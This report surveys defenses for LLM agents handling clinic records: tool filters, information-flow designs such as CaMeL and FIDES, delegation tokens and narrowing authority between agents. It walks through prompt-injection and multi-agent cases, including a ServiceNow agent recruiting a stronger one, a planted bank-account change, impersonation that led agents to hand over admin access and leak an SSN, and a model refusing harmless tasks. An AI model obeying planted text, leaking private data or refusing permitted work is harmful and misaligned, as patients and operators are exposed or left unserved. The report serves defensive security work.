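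Shavit tested the checks separately and together on recorded AgentDojo runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The checks blocked calls to unlisted tools and calls made too early, and flagged calls with unexpected arguments for review.

| Checks | Attack success | Harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
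| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| All checks | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Also checking the order of steps lowers attack success by only about two percentage points and nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call.

Shavit also compared AgentDojo's built-in defenses on the same 76 tasks. Marking outside text with delimiters barely helped, with attacks succeeding 40.2% of the time. Repeating the user's request after each tool call reduced the attack success rate to 25.4%. A classifier that looked for planted instructions lowered it to 7.9%, but completed tasks fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. The tool filter did best, with 6.5% of attacks succeeding and 69.7% of tasks completed. A clinic could reasonably start with a simple defense like this filter.

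The audit's figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from recordings. After a refusal, a live agent might find another way to carry out an attack or finish a legitimate task. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the audit beats the tool filter.

Shavit reduced the false alarms by exempting tools that only read the user's own data. With the tool and argument checks in place, this cut the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 8.8%, and the audit caught as many of the calls that wrote or sent something as before. The exemption assumes that reading alone does no harm. That is a poor assumption for a clinic, where opening a chart without a reason may itself be a privacy violation.

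A small live trial suggests that newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attack much better. GPT-5.2, with no defense added, followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a 10% success rate for the attack, and its wording has been public since 2024.

### Knowing in advance what a task needs

A person or a model has to predict what a task will require. In Shavit's test, the plan omitted a necessary tool in at least 15% of harmless tasks and left the arguments open in 61% of its steps. AgentDojo probably makes this prediction look easier than it is, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

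The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks, which take about seven steps on average and involve several applications. The text the agent reads from outside sources includes instructions it should follow, such as a request to log in before paying. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks without a defense, 8% with the tool filter and 7% with Progent. The tool filter removed tools that had looked unnecessary at the start. Progent's policies contained small mistakes that accumulated over long tasks, until they blocked almost every useful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed 25% with Progent, down from 52%. But when Ma and colleagues tested Progent on the same benchmark with two smaller models, each completed less than 7% of the tasks.

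Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. A clinic's requests could fall into any of their three groups:

- The request specifies everything: "Send this letter to the kidney clinic at this address."
- The request specifies the action but not the details: "Send the letter to the specialist named in the last note."
- The request leaves the action itself to a document: "Do whatever the discharge letter asks."

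On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases in the last group, compared with 43% to 64% in the other two. The last group had only four tasks, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a higher rate makes sense. If a document is supposed to tell the agent what to do, an attacker's addition can look like another instruction. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% in every group, often by allowing only read-only tools when the request named no action. An agent restricted this way couldn't do what a discharge letter asks unless someone approved more access.

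Even the referral may need a record that nobody listed, such as the patient's allergies. Testing a policy on many plausible requests before using it can reveal such gaps. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) did this for a fictional company. A model generated requests that staff might make, and 46 of them needed a permission that their department's written limits didn't include. After a review of those cases widened three limits and clarified two policies, only three mismatches remained. A clinic could run the same test on its past referrals, which would be better evidence than invented requests.

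### When a model writes the policy

A model can also turn a clearly stated rule into the wrong policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a typical mistake in which "the assigned nurse" becomes anyone with the role of nurse, and another in which the model drops a condition such as "for their team". The resulting policy runs without an error but gives access to too many people.

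Given a single prompt, Claude correctly translated 15.3% of 372 written access rules into code for a widely used policy engine. In most cases it produced no usable code, which is easy to notice. A second system split the work into stages, limited the model to the organization's list of roles and records, and tested the result. It translated 50.3% of the rules correctly.

The single prompt produced code for 77 of the rules. Of those policies, 74% passed every test, compared with 90.9% for the staged system on the same rules. Five of the 77 rules limited people to their own records, and the single prompt omitted that limit in three. The sample is tiny, but such an omission would be a serious mistake in a patient portal. A policy counted as correct if it passed automatically generated tests, but those tests may reflect the same misunderstanding of a rule as the policy.

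Checking a policy's format doesn't catch mistakes such as giving the wrong nurse access. In *Reparo* (2026), automatic repair made 99% to 100% of model-written policies valid, but a valid policy can still contain such mistakes.

For a routine job like the referral, a person can write the policy once, without a model, and leave blanks for the patient and the specialist. The record system can then fill them in from the doctor's order. If the agent needs more access, it can request it. The clinic might let it read the same patient's allergy list without interrupting the doctor, but a new recipient should always need the doctor's approval, because the clinic can't undo the disclosure once a stranger has read the letter.

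## Controlling which records reach the model and where they go next

The referral agent is allowed to read the patient's latest note and to send a letter to the kidney clinic. Suppose the note also mentions that the patient is having marriage counselling, and the agent copies that sentence into the letter. Both calls pass their checks, because the first check runs before the agent has used the text, and the second covers only the tool, patient and recipient, which are all permitted. An attacker can exploit the same gap by planting text that makes an agent collect data with one permitted call and send it out with another. Closing the gap requires rules about what happens to data between calls.

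### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test for this danger. Until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

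The worst attacks need all three. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message with a hidden instruction (A), collects private messages from the inbox (B) and forwards them to the attacker (C).

The referral agent also has all three, since the latest note may contain text pasted from another hospital's letter. The clinic could remove any one of them, but doing so would have a drawback.

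| Property removed | What the clinic would do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Show the agent only text that the clinic's own staff wrote | Findings from other hospitals |
| Private data | Withhold the chart | The referral letter |
| Free sending | Allow only recipients in the clinic's directory, or have the doctor approve each letter | Some speed, and automatic letters to new specialists |

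The first option can fail because a filter that checks who wrote a note will pass a staff note that quotes an outsider. The third option is the practical one, and it matches Meta's suggestion for the email assistant. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta recommends supervision by a person or another reliable check.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer, so an agent that follows it could still mention the counselling. It is also coarse, since one laboratory value and a thirty-year chart both count as private data. Finer controls limit what the model reads or track the data afterwards. A clinic can also forbid certain combinations of actions across a session and block outgoing data at the network level.

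### Removing identifiers

Scopes and argument rules can already restrict the agent to one patient and a few types of record. Software can then remove details that the model doesn't need. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) describes de-identification as removing direct identifiers, such as medical record numbers, and indirect ones, such as zip codes. For example, the model could draft the referral letter with placeholders, and ordinary code could then fill in the patient's name and date of birth.

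De-identification works well for separate fields but badly for free text, where names and relatives' diagnoses can appear anywhere. Software has to recognize each one, and if it removes everything that might identify someone, it will remove medical facts too. Aroua and colleagues find that stronger privacy protection often makes models substantially worse at clinical work. Their review covers many techniques, including some used in training, so it doesn't quantify the effect of de-identification alone.

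Numbers are a separate problem, because a service can't calculate a risk score from a value that someone has deleted. A common answer is to add random noise to each value before it leaves. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, show why this fails when an agent makes several disclosures. One of their examples is a liver score:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

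If the agent adds fresh noise each time an outside service requests a patient's level of AST, a liver enzyme, the service can average the answers. After q requests, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√q. Related values also leak information. For example, a noisy body mass index gives the service more information about the height and weight it already has.

RootGuard adds noise to each original value once, stores the result and calculates everything else from the stored values, so a sixteenth request returns the same number as the first. With fresh noise for each request, a simulated attacker's average error in estimating the true values fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after sixteen. With RootGuard, it did not fall. RootGuard was also more accurate on eight medical calculations, with an average error of 7.8% against 20.3% at one privacy setting.

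This method suits outside calculators better than referral letters, because a kidney specialist needs the true results. Anshumaan and colleagues also assume that software has already found every sensitive value, but finding them is the hard part in a free-text note.

### Checking access before retrieval

Many agents find records by searching for documents related to a question and adding them to the prompt. If the access check comes after that, the model already has the document. In *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), the check comes between the search and the retrieval:

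1. The search returns only the identifiers of documents that might be relevant.
2. A gate, written in ordinary code, compares each document's label with the user's role and the patients assigned to that user.
3. The system retrieves the permitted documents and gives them to the model.

The gate never receives the wording of the request, so persuasive phrasing cannot widen a user's access. The agent has no credentials of its own and works with the permissions of whoever is using it, so a receptionist gets only a receptionist's access. This avoids the confused deputy problem, in which users reach records they aren't allowed to see because the agent runs on a shared service account with broader permissions.

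Thornton and colleagues paired 24 invented users with 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a clinic, for 2,520 possible disclosures. The gate allowed 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as its policy specified, which is expected of code that applies a policy mechanically. Of the refusals, 367 involved someone with the right role but no recorded relationship with the patient, so a gate that checked only roles would have allowed 626 disclosures.

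The gate's main weakness was its labels. When six models, in seven configurations, labeled the documents in place of a person, they chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With these labels, the gate wrongly allowed 9 to 64 disclosures and wrongly refused 26 to 100, depending on the configuration.

When a model labeled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed from one run to another. A majority vote across the runs did not solve this. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote produced 66 wrongful disclosures, more than any single run. In another test, on 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases, the most accurate model agreed with the court-based answer 87.8% of the time but would have permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures.

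Thornton and colleagues argue that a document can show what it contains, but an organization has to decide who may read it. They propose having models draft the descriptive labels and an accountable person approve the list of roles, though they haven't tested this. They scored the models against one person's labels, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. The models' answers also changed between runs, and that finding doesn't depend on the person's judgment.

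Free text is a problem here too, because each label covers a whole document. The models' mistakes about sensitivity were concentrated in records that mixed clinical and financial material. If the clinic strictly labels the note about kidney disease and marriage counselling, the agent loses the kidney history, while a looser label lets it see both. The gate also has no control over a document once the model has it.

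### Separating the plan from the data

Information-flow control labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents, combines this with a strict division of work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts:

- A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program and never sees the data that the tools return.
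- An interpreter runs the program, stores each result as a variable and tracks where it came from. It can check a policy before each tool call.
- A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text when the program needs a summary or a particular fact.

For the referral, the program might look like this, with invented tool names:

```
problems = read_problem_list(patient)
labs     = read_lab_results(patient)
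note     = read_latest_note(patient)
letter   = quarantined_model("Draft a referral", problems, labs, note)
send_letter(recipient, letter)
```

A planted sentence in the note reaches only the quarantined model, so it could change the wording of the letter but can't add a sixth line to the program. If the planner had written two alternative steps, the note could influence which one ran but couldn't add a third.

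In early tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much safer than simple defenses, with a fairly modest loss of completed tasks. Later tests showed similar protection but a larger loss. Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses using attacks that adapt to the defense. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran CaMeL separately on each agent.

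| Model | Harmless tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Attack success, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1%, 53.6% | 1.5%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6%, 73.2% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4%, 38.1% | 36.1%, 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3%, 42.3% | 24.6%, 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8%, 13.4% | 2.1%, 0% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test, and this partly explains its low scores. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it. The few attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another.

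With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 13 percentage points of usefulness for no measured gain in security, since none of the 949 attacks worked on it without CaMeL. CaMeL may still help such a model, because these attacks were fixed, and some adaptive attacks in a large public competition worked on every leading model tested. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on tool calls, so the table shows only the effect of separating the plan from the data. Adding policies would probably stop more attacks but also block more legitimate work.

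Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If the note shows that the agent also needs the allergy list, a program without that step can't add it. In other failures, one agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program continued. A referral program could make the same mistake by using last year's kidney results in place of current ones.

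The interpreter's tracking also has a gap. Suppose a program uses one address if the note mentions dialysis and another if it doesn't. Both addresses are in the program, so the interpreter may treat the chosen one as trusted even though the note determined the choice. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this flaw.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner adapt as it works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label can list who may read it, and the integrity label records whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

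readers(letter) = readers(results) ∩ readers(note)

Suppose the doctor, the nurse and the kidney specialist may read the laboratory results, but only the doctor and the counsellor may read a separate counselling note. Only the doctor may read a letter that draws on both, so the system won't send it to the specialist. This keeps the counselling information from the specialist, provided that it is in its own document.

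The result is also untrusted if any part of it is untrusted. So once the planner has read an outsider's text, a strict policy would block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing such text in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. Data that wouldn't change the planner's labels stays visible. If the task requires a fact from the hidden text, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

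With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 (both 2024 models). With the policies turned off, practical attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the planner was not enough alone.

This approach suits tasks that Costa and colleagues call "data independent", meaning that the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete them whatever the data contained. Sending a fixed document to a fixed address qualifies. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" does not, because the planner's next step depends on what the list contains. In a clinic, "follow the instructions in the discharge letter" has the same problem.

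### One letter, two possible addresses

The clinic could use this policy for the referral:

```
allow send_letter when source(recipient) == doctor_request
                  and  recipient in readers(letter)
```

In the first case, the doctor picks the kidney clinic from the directory while ordering the referral, so the address comes from the doctor's request. The order also adds the clinic to the permitted readers of the documents the letter uses. Both conditions hold, so the letter goes out.

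In the second case, the doctor asks the agent to write to "the specialist named in the last letter", and that letter is a scanned document. The quarantined model finds an address in the scan, so the address comes from the document and not from the doctor's request. The first condition fails, and the system holds the new letter until the doctor confirms the address.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE, a defense with a similar rule. It accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% whether the user had specified everything or left the action to a document, and it reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

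Looking up the specialist's name in the directory would reduce the number of held letters. The scan would still influence who received the letter, but an attacker could only choose among specialists the clinic already knew.

Neither condition tests whether the letter is accurate. In both cases the letter draws on an untrusted note, and a policy that required trusted text would block every referral that quoted another hospital. The clinic could have ordinary code copy the laboratory results into the letter, so that planted text couldn't alter that copy. But someone still has to judge how urgent the referral is. That judgement may depend on an outside hospital's account, and a label recording where the account came from doesn't establish that it is true.

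### Leaks through ordinary requests

An outsider may also get private data simply by asking the agent for help. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe an agent that knows a man's mental health diagnosis, which his former wife wants. They tested three approaches, none of which used prompt injection:

- She asks the agent to fill in its section of a shared document.
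- She gives it a list of true and false records and asks it to delete the false ones. Whatever remains is true.
- She asks it to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write the details there.

One existing defense was a long prompt that told the agent to check identities and get consent before answering a request for information. The three approaches still extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, largely because the agent didn't recognize the approaches as requests for information.

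The researchers' own system, FLOWSEAL, labels each record with its owner, and code intercepts every attempt to write or share. The system allows data to go to recipients the owner trusts. For an unknown recipient, a separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". Leaks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks that needed no private data, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defenses.

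The verdict comes from a model, as in two of Lee and colleagues' gates. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with one that approved everything, the first approach extracted 24.9% of the items. A model that blocked everything reduced that to 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks because every recipient was unknown and the simulated owner ignored requests for permission.

In a test where the records' owner was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL's agent shared only 32.7% of the records it should have shared, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defenses. It shared less mostly because it asked for consent less often. This is the most important result for a clinic because a referral is this kind of authorized sharing. An agent that failed to send two-thirds of referral letters would be of little use, so the clinic should record the doctor's order as permission before the agent starts.

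### Approvals that nobody reads

In most of these designs, a person decides when the rules can't. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent confirmation requests cause fatigue and give attackers a chance to manipulate the person who answers. Meta acknowledges that its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The Norwegian hospital's emergency overrides had a similar problem, because staff used them so often that no single use stood out.

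Labels can reduce the number of approvals needed. Suppose a clinic sends 40 referrals a day, and in two of them the address comes from a scanned document. If doctors had to approve every letter, 38 of the 40 requests would be routine. A label check would hold only the other two for approval, and a busy doctor is more likely to read those properly.

The approval request should show the full address, the document it came from and the directory's address for the same specialist, if there is one. Ordinary code should fill in these details from the labels. If the agent wrote the explanation, planted text that supplied a false address could also supply a convincing reason to approve it.

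## Passing work and authority between agents

So far, one referral agent has done the whole job. A clinic could instead divide the job among several agents, so that the one that reads letters from other hospitals can't send anything. This would help the clinic follow Meta's Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of three risky properties. But the agents then have to pass work to each other, along with some of the doctor's authority. When the third agent in line requests laboratory results, the record server has to determine which doctor the request comes from, which patient it concerns, and what that agent may do.

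### How one agent hands work to another

A developer can wrap an agent as a tool on an MCP server. The first agent calls it like any other tool, and the second agent's answer comes back as the result. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025, suits longer jobs and agents that belong to different organizations. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, it standardizes four things:

- An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
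- A task is the unit of work, with an ID, a current state and a history.
- A message carries text, files or structured data.
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a draft letter.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. A clinic can use an outside company's scheduling agent without seeing its code, but the clinic can't check what that agent does with a patient's details.

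Any agent can write "Dr. Lee needs patient 347's kidney results" in an A2A message, including one that has followed a planted instruction. The credential travels separately, in the header of the web request. An early version of Google's A2A specification requires the receiving server to verify who is sending each request. The server itself must then decide what that caller may do. For the referral, a signed token should therefore state the doctor, the patient and the permitted actions, and the record server should ignore any claims about them in the message.

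Version 1.0 of A2A added a task state for "authorization required", according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent can pause mid-task to ask for more authority, and the request passes back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. However, AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If Dr. Lee approves a request for the allergy list, the clinic's own software has to limit that approval to patient 347 and end it when the referral ends.

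### A weak agent that recruited a stronger one

When agents pass on a user's full authority, they can expose data to someone who isn't allowed to see it. AppOmni, a security company, tested Now Assist, a set of agents on the business platform ServiceNow. A user with few permissions planted an instruction in a support ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorize the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one. The second agent opened a ticket that the first user wasn't allowed to see and copied its contents into the first user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time.

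Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the task, so both agents had the administrator's access and every permission check passed. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with an extra agent in between. The product also grouped agents into teams and let them find each other by default, so nobody had to decide that these two should work together.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended the behavior, and it clarified its documentation. The researcher, Aaron Costello, told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was more alarming than an ordinary bug because the behavior was intended. AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring such agents, recommends a separate team of agents for each kind of job and human approval for tools that change records or send email.

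### Recording who passed the work on

OAuth has a standard method for passing on authority, called token exchange. An agent presents its token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the next service. The new token can record the acting parties in a field called `act`. After a referral has passed through three agents, a simplified token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dr-lee",
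  "scope": "patient/Observation.rs",
  "act": {
    "sub": "laboratory-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "letter-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
    }
  }
}
```

The laboratory agent is acting for Dr. Lee. It got the work from the letter agent, which got it from the coordinator. Another field, `may_act`, can restrict who may act for the doctor.

This record helps an investigator, but it doesn't reduce anyone's access. The list of agents would look the same even if the scope at every step were `user/*.cruds`, which covers every record the doctor can open. An agent can ask for fewer scopes when it exchanges a token, but token exchange doesn't require it to.

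The record of earlier actors is also weaker evidence than it appears. Current standards treat those actors as "informational only", according to a February 2026 draft at the IETF, the standards body that maintains OAuth. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how an attacker could combine steps from two or more genuine tokens into a chain that never happened. This is possible because the steps are not individually signed.

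Several proposed standards, all still works in progress, try to fix this. Token exchange has no standard way to preserve and validate the path across a series of exchanges, according to an April draft from the IETF (2026). *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for doing so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes representing acting parties consistently across different kinds of token. Even a fully verified chain would only prove who passed the work on, so the clinic needs another mechanism to narrow the authority.

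### Narrowing the authority at each step

Attenuation means reducing authority each time someone passes it on. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a way to do this called the Agentic Principal Chain. A principal is any person or agent that acts, and the chain begins with the person who made the request. Each principal has a scope with four parts:

- R is the set of resources it may use, such as one patient's chart.
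- A is the set of action types it may take, such as reading or sending.
- D is the set of data classes it may handle.
- X is the set of action combinations that the system forbids within one session.

When an agent passes work on, a gateway outside the models combines the sender's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiving agent keeps only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every prohibition that appears in either. A handoff can therefore never add permissions or remove prohibitions. The gateway signs the resulting scope and checks every tool call against it, so an agent cannot widen its own scope.

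In the referral, the coordinator asks the letter agent for a draft, and the letter agent asks the laboratory agent for results:

| | Resources | Actions | Data classes | Forbidden combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's scope | Patient 347's chart, the kidney clinic's address | Read, draft, send referral | Clinical, contact details | Read + send elsewhere |
| Letter agent's role | All charts | Read, draft, delete | Clinical, contact details | Draft + delete |
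| Letter agent's scope | Patient 347's chart | Read, draft | Clinical, contact details | Both of the above |
| Laboratory agent's role | All laboratory results | Read, order test | Clinical | Order test + approve test |
| Laboratory agent's scope | Patient 347's laboratory results | Read | Clinical | All of the above |

Suppose someone plants an instruction in an outside laboratory's report for the laboratory agent to open patient 348's results or order a test. The agent's role normally allows both actions, but the gateway blocks them during this referral.

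The ban on certain combinations of calls applies across the whole session, even when different agents make the calls. Once the laboratory agent has read the results, the coordinator can't send anything to an address outside the referral. Checking each call separately would miss the combination, because the read and the send may each be legitimate on their own.

A coarse version of the rule would also block the referral, which involves reading a chart and then sending a letter. The clinic in the example avoids this with a "send referral" tool that can send only to the address in the doctor's order. The gateway treats that tool as a different type of action from "send elsewhere". Muruaga's model also lets the person who starts a session declare exceptions in advance, but a general exception for reading and sending would remove the protection.

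### Why the possible damage cannot grow

Muruaga also limits how much damage a chain of agents can do. Each resource gets a harm score between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling on the total harm it may risk. The resources an agent can still reach are those in its scope with a score no higher than what remains of its budget:

reach = R ∩ {r : harm(r) ≤ ceiling − used}

The proof compares an agent with the one that gave it the work. The receiving agent's R contains nothing that the sender's R lacks. The receiving agent's ceiling is no higher than the sender's, and it inherits the amount already used, so its remaining budget is no larger. It can therefore reach nothing that the sender could not. The same argument applies at every later handoff.

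Suppose the letter agent has a ceiling of 0.6 and has used 0.1, which leaves 0.5. The laboratory agent has a ceiling of 0.4 and inherits the 0.1, which leaves 0.3. The laboratory agent then cannot access a resource with a score of 0.4, even if that resource is within its scope. If agents did not inherit the amount used, an agent close to its limit could hand the rest of the job to a new agent with a full budget.

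The proof shows only that reach cannot grow. Reach can still stay the same at every step if the clinic defines the roles too broadly. Someone also has to choose sensible harm scores.

### How well the chain worked in tests

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, assuming an attacker fully controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test inserted the attacker's call directly, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have resisted. The test covered 609 combinations of a task and an attack.

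| Attacker's goal | Attack success without the chain | With the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% in all four domains |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Create or change entries, such as calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The forbidden combinations provided much of the protection against theft. For the other two goals, the main protection was checking each action against a description of the task, which someone declares before the session starts. Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as adding a calendar event. The other four deleted files, and they succeeded because nobody had forbidden reading followed by deleting.

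On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from that list, 39.9% of them succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that did harm directly succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action. Inserting a false laboratory result into an otherwise correct referral letter would be this kind of attack.

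The protection also blocked legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of user tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. In the banking domain, refusing these actions reduced the share of tasks completed from 68.8% to 50%.

Muruaga also tried 23 attacks designed to get around the system. One successful attack read the data in one session and sent it in another, which worked because the history of actions resets with each session. This gap matters because a clinic's agents may run many sessions a day and leave notes for each other. Muruaga devised all 23 attacks, and an outside team might have found others.

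The AgentDojo results are also weak evidence about delegation, because each test used only one agent. When Muruaga ran Progent with handwritten policies on the same benchmark, it also stopped every attack, and the agent completed about as many tasks. A clinic with a single agent may therefore gain little from the more complex system. The evidence for narrowing authority between agents is the proof and 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, all of which gave the expected result.

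### A team that breaks a rule its members keep

Authority narrows as work passes down a chain of agents, but text also comes back up. The laboratory agent can't send mail, but its answer goes to the letter agent and then to the coordinator, which can send mail. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore treats every link between two agents as two-way and judges an agent partly by what it could reach through other agents. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

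Alhindi tested the problem on the seL4 kernel with an invented accounts team of five agents. The coordinator assigns the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. The email agent reads messages from suppliers, and the invoice agent compares their invoices with the firm's orders and receipts. A fourth agent approves payments, and a fifth sends the money. Each agent, on its own, follows the Rule of Two.

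Before the team of agents ran, a program mapped every route text could take between them, including through a shared ledger. It looked for any agent that could receive both untrusted text and private data and could also change or send something. Four of the five agents, all but the email agent, met that description, so the team as a whole broke the rule.

Alhindi then sent the team a malicious email that appeared to come from a supplier's usual address. It contained a genuine invoice and a planted note about a new bank account. The kernel enforced every permission correctly, but in 23 of 40 runs the email and invoice agents passed the note on to the coordinator. In 7 runs, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those it also changed the accounts of two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to the supplier would have gone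 to the false account.

To fix this, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, a small program with no language model in it. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, the note never reached any agent and no account changed.

A clinic could use a parser for laboratory reports that arrive as coded values. A parser wouldn't work for a specialist's letter, because the agents need the text itself. The clinic would instead have to withhold either private data or the power to act from any agent the letter could influence, or cut some of the links between agents.

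The test covered one team, one email and one older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The check also requires a team whose members and links are fixed in advance, so it would not cover agents that create new agents as they work.

### Following the path while agents run

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that instead checks the route during the task. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which means that central rules apply to every agent and no agent can change them. It draws a graph of the task, adding an arrow whenever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to the call against its rules.

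In one of their examples, a user installs a web search agent from an unknown source. Hidden instructions make it ask the household's smart lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does and obeys. SEAgent stops this with a rule that can be paraphrased as:

```
deny   unverified agent -> any steps -> tool above low sensitivity
```

The same rule could stop an outside scheduling agent from asking a clinic's record agent to change a chart, no matter how many agents passed the request along.

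SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero, and no attacks succeeded on InjecAgent. Both benchmarks use a single agent, though, and Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defense between agents only in case studies. They also tested usefulness with teams of agents, but without security labels or rules, so they didn't measure how many legitimate handovers the rules would block.

In a separate single-agent test, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks. Both times, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, but a clinic could hardly label every outside letter that way. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default.

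### Two weeks with six agents

Most of these tests used scripted tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to interact with six agents and encouraged them to make the agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email accounts, persistent memory, a shared chat service and unrestricted shell access. The study reports individual cases, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Tighter permissions would have prevented some of the damage.

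One researcher persuaded an agent to keep a "constitution" for the chat server in an online document, which the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added instructions that led the agent to remove people from the server and try to get another agent to shut down. The agent also sent the document's link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

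Several failures came from uncertainty about who was asking. A researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent noticed the different account ID and refused to cooperate, but in a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. Alhindi's kernel prevents this kind of impersonation between agents by tagging each tool call with a number that identifies the caller and that the caller can't change.

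An agent refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email. When the stranger asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. In a clinic, a second agent that requests "the full note for context" could receive the same kinds of sensitive details, even with no attacker involved.

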